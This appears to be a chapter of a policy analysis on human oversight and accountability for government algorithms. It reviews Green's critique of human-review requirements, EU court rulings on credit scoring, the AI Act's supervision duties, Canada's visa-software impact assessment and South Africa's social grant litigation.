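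The easiest evidence to collect would come from assessors. The department could use the software to ask them which level they would have chosen, even if their answer didn't change the result, and then check which kinds of people they and the software most often disagreed about. Assessors were already asked for reasons when they used the old override function, but the department monitored it to stop unauthorised use. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, officials couldn't tell them.

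## Reviews of the rules meant to restore checks

When Australian senators voted to let aged-care assessors override the algorithm again, they chose lawmakers' most common remedy, giving a person the final say. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents that rely on this remedy. Green, who also ran the bail experiment with Chen, compared what the documents expect of human reviewers with what researchers have found reviewers can do.

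### Forty-one policies that rely on a person

Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. Green found them through searches and reading, so they aren't a representative sample of the world's laws. He sorted them by their main requirement.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
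|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on important decisions that software makes alone | 20 | The EU's data protection law | An organisation can avoid the limits by having someone approve the output without checking it |
| A person who is free to depart from the output | 14 | Canada's rules for high-impact federal decisions | People tend to make decisions worse when they override |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | None of the policies defines the word |

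The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement suggest that reviewers should have the authority to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the other evidence. Green argues that none of this reliably helps. Judges can already disagree with risk scores and mostly do so badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and people still follow software too readily after training. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system thought the matches were right three times as often as they were.

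European and British regulators warn in their guidance that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. This could push reviewers to reverse correct decisions. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases, so a perfect reviewer would override it five times. If a regulator expects at least 15 overrides, the reviewer would have to reverse ten correct decisions to look independent.

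Green's other main criticism is that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to defend. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. The people who chose the system had far more control over its accuracy than the detective did, so the detective is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

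Courts have relied on human discretion in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the court's reassurance means little if the score is allowed to change one.

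The evidence supports Green's pessimism about a lone official reviewing a score, but it is more mixed than he suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child protection tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. The later trial in Colorado found that teams of social workers did better with a score than without one. Most of Green's evidence concerns accuracy, and a judge who is bad at predicting missed court dates might still refuse an unlawful order. His evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on reviewers to catch errors, but a weaker reason to do without them.

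### Making the institution justify the system first

Green wants the agency's leaders to show that a system is suitable before anyone uses it for important decisions. He doesn't want to remove the reviewers and leave the software to decide alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be. A trustworthy algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In cases between these extremes, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Researchers could run these experiments cheaply on members of the public first,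 and then on the officials who would use the system.

The agency would then publish its reasons and evidence, and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This arrangement fits Bovens's definition of accountability well. The agency must answer to an elected council with written evidence, and the council can refuse permission. It might have helped in Robodebt, where officials left income averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet. They could have left it out of a public report too, but publishing the report would have given welfare lawyers a chance to ask how the department planned to calculate the debts.

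Green plays down a drawback of his proposal. The agency must justify the software but not the human decisions it would replace, so a good system might wait for years while officials go on making worse decisions. By Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates, that could keep thousands of people in jail needlessly. A fairer rule would require the agency to measure its officials' errors as well, as Amsterdam did before it tried Smart Check. Green's article reviews other people's rules and proposes a new one, but it offers no evidence that agencies make better choices when they have to get approval.

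### The case for software that overseers can question

Other scholars think automation could make government easier to supervise. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their colleagues made this argument about discrimination, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) extends it to American government as a whole.

Caputo starts with a problem that existed long before AI. As agencies become more expert, judges, legislators and the public find it harder to follow what they do. Courts have responded by demanding records and reasons, but these have grown so long that they are hard to follow too. One recent change to a single number in an air pollution standard took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency published about 200 pages to explain it. Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders search such a record, find the assumptions that matter and test them at much lower cost.

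He proposes three legal rules for agencies that use AI themselves:

- The agency would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- If an update changed a system so much that it amounted to amending a rule, the agency would have to go through a legal process, as it would for any other amendment.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its system to a set standard. They would no longer defer to its expertise alone.

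The rule on updates addresses a real problem, as the unannounced rule changes in Colorado's benefits system showed. But someone has to decide which changes are large enough to fall under it. A rule that covered new models but not new prompts would miss changes like the one in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, where an instruction to be selective brought back a racial gap.

The effect of deferring to audits depends even more on the details. The American health algorithm would have passed an audit of how well it predicted its target, cost. If a court had deferred to that audit, Black patients would have found it harder to challenge the software than if nobody had audited it. Caputo acknowledges that understanding a decision is necessary for accountability but not enough to ensure it. His proposals are untested, and he says they would need trials, monitoring and legal safeguards in each field.

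### Europe's right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

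The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether software decides alone or helps a person decide. But the article may not apply if an official signs whatever the software recommends. Regulators say that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, so regulators have to find out what the official actually did.

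The right to human intervention also applies only after a decision has been made, and the person affected has to ask for it. Green objects that many people won't know about the right, and that others will suffer harm while they wait.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed one gap in the rules by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

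Before the ruling, a customer could be stuck between a lender that had made a decision but couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could explain the score but said it hadn't made a decision. The judgment makes the company with the information answerable for it. Public agencies that buy scores from a supplier could face the same question.

The "draws strongly" test covers a lender that nearly always follows the score, but it may not cover a weaker influence. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, professionals largely ignored a biased model, but it still shifted their choices towards men. A woman rejected in this way would struggle to prove that the employer had drawn strongly on the model.

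In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

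Together, the two rulings answer most of Bovens's questions. The scoring company must explain itself to the customer, and to a regulator or a judge if she complains, and it may have to pay a fine or compensation. Only a study of companies' later decisions could show whether customers now get better explanations or fewer wrongful refusals.

### The AI Act's duty to supervise

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. These systems include many that public bodies use for benefits and employers use for hiring. The reviewer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

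These are the elements of "meaningful" oversight that Green doubts. Awareness seems particularly weak, since the Joint Research Centre's warning seemed to help little. The power to stop a system is more promising, though the experiments on oversight didn't test it.

National regulators will enforce these duties and can impose large fines on companies. But each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a welfare agency might face a much weaker penalty than a bank for breaking the same rule.

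None of this can be tested yet because the duties for high-risk systems are not in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems for uses such as benefits and hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. An agency that automates its decisions in the meantime can establish its staffing and routines before the duty to supervise begins.

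### Canada's published assessment of its visa software

Disclosure is a different kind of check, in which an organisation publishes how its system works and outsiders are supposed to scrutinise it. Canada requires its federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places a system at one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. According to Green, a person must make the final decision if the likely impact is "high" or "very high".

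*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of software that sorts applications for visitor visas. The software approves some applicants' eligibility automatically, and an officer then checks whether there is another reason to keep them out, such as a security concern. Only officers can refuse applicants, and they don't see the software's rules or its analysis.

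The design keeps officers from seeing the score, so they can't defer to it. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, praised its documentation and suggested trying more complex methods, but the immigration department kept a simple decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Software that can only approve people can still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose 80 applicants from each of two countries deserve a visa. The software approves 60 from the first country and 20 from the second, and officers decide the rest. If officers wrongly refuse one in ten of the deserving applicants they review, they will refuse two people from the first country and six from the second. The applicants whom officers review will probably also wait longer. Refusal rates for each country would reveal this difference, but a statement that the software refuses nobody would not.

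Outsiders can learn little about this question from the assessment. Only nine of its 65 risk questions require a written explanation. It refers to bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but many of these documents aren't public. It mentions bias testing for gender but does not substantially address nationality or wealth, which applicants worry about. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and its answers put the system at level 2, "moderate" impact.

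To find out how applicants saw the process, Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit. Only about 5 percent fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. Some people compared bank balances to guess how much an officer would consider enough. One person was puzzled that a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover had been refused for having too little money. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them.

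People who post on Reddit aren't typical applicants, and none of them could know how the software had sorted their case. Officers made the refusals, so the posts aren't evidence that the software was unfair, but they do suggest that the published assessment didn't answer applicants' questions. Das and colleagues add that guesswork can also do harm, because applicants who tailor their documents to a rumour may give officers more to verify and slow down everyone's case.

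In Bovens's terms, the department gives an account of the system, and a peer reviewer and the public can read it. But the department rates the seriousness of its own system, and an applicant who disagrees with a rating of "moderate" has no obvious way to change it. This kind of disclosure is most useful to people who already have power over the department, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee.

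### South Africa's social grant in court

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no income. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month, roughly half what government statisticians consider enough to buy food. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated an automated result as definitive. Software looked for income in applicants' bank accounts and in government databases.

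The bank check could count any deposit as income. If a woman's brother lent her money for a funeral, or a neighbour without an account asked her to receive a payment for him, the software might classify her as not needing the grant. An official could have cleared this up quickly by asking her about the deposit, but her appeal was online too.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. Policy choices, including the income threshold, may have caused much of the fall. The grant was already mainly digital when it had 16 million recipients, so online applications alone don't explain the fall.

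Green lists South Africa's data protection law among those that prohibit fully automated decisions by default. The relevant part took effect in 2020, the year the grant began, and should have made officials cautious. Such laws usually exempt decisions that another law authorises, so the grant system didn't necessarily break it. But millions of people still depended on an automated check.

The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began a court case in July 2023. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional. According to the IEJ's statement *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court held that the bank and database checks were unlawful and that accepting only online applications was irrational. Fasken's *Breaking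 barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) reports that applicants must also be able to present new evidence when they appeal. Without new evidence, an appeal can repeat any mistake in the original records.

The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that at the hearing in August 2026, the two groups told the judges that the databases had a 33 percent error rate and that 99 percent of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the case. If they mean that a third of refusals were wrong, and if the people who appealed were typical of everyone refused, about a third of appeals should have succeeded, rather than 1 percent. The people who appealed may have had weaker or stronger cases than the rest, but the gap is large enough that the government ought to explain it.

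This is the strongest check considered so far. Ministers had to answer to independent judges, who heard evidence from both sides, and the High Court could strike down the rule for everyone, whereas each tribunal ruling in Robodebt helped only one person.

It is also very slow. South African law normally suspends a court's order during an appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled in late November 2026, 22 months after the High Court's judgment. Someone wrongly refused in all 22 months would have missed about R8,100. The delay has also held up a permanent income support policy, which the Treasury insisted should wait for the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

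About 8 million people now receive the grant, but that number has recovered from a low point for what could be several reasons, so the recovery can't be credited to the court. If the judgment stands, a better test would be to compare refusals and successful appeals before and after the agency changes its checks.

### Laws that give software more power or officials less protection

Governments are also writing laws that remove checks. According to a July iTnews report, Australia's 2026 disability support bill would let computers exercise discretion and form a state of mind for legal purposes. Many benefits laws require an official to be "satisfied" of something before deciding, such as that a support is reasonable for a particular person, and a tribunal can ask that official what satisfied her.

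Australian laws that allow automated decisions commonly treat the computer's decision as that of a senior official. This establishes who is accountable, and a claimant can still appeal. But the official may never have heard of the claimant, and can explain only how the system was set up. To ask useful questions, the tribunal would need the system's rules and the data it used about the claimant.

In the United States, some officials have become easier to dismiss. Caputo describes a February 2026 rule that creates a class of career posts whose holders can be dismissed at will, without the usual procedures and appeals. In June the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads the court's recent decisions as an attempt to clarify who is responsible for what the government does, and voters can indeed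 judge a president more easily than an official they have never heard of.

Both changes affect what happens when agencies use software, though neither mentions it. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An official in one of the new posts who notices an AI system sending out unlawful demands would have less job protection, which the Lawfare agenda lists among officials' reasons to resist.
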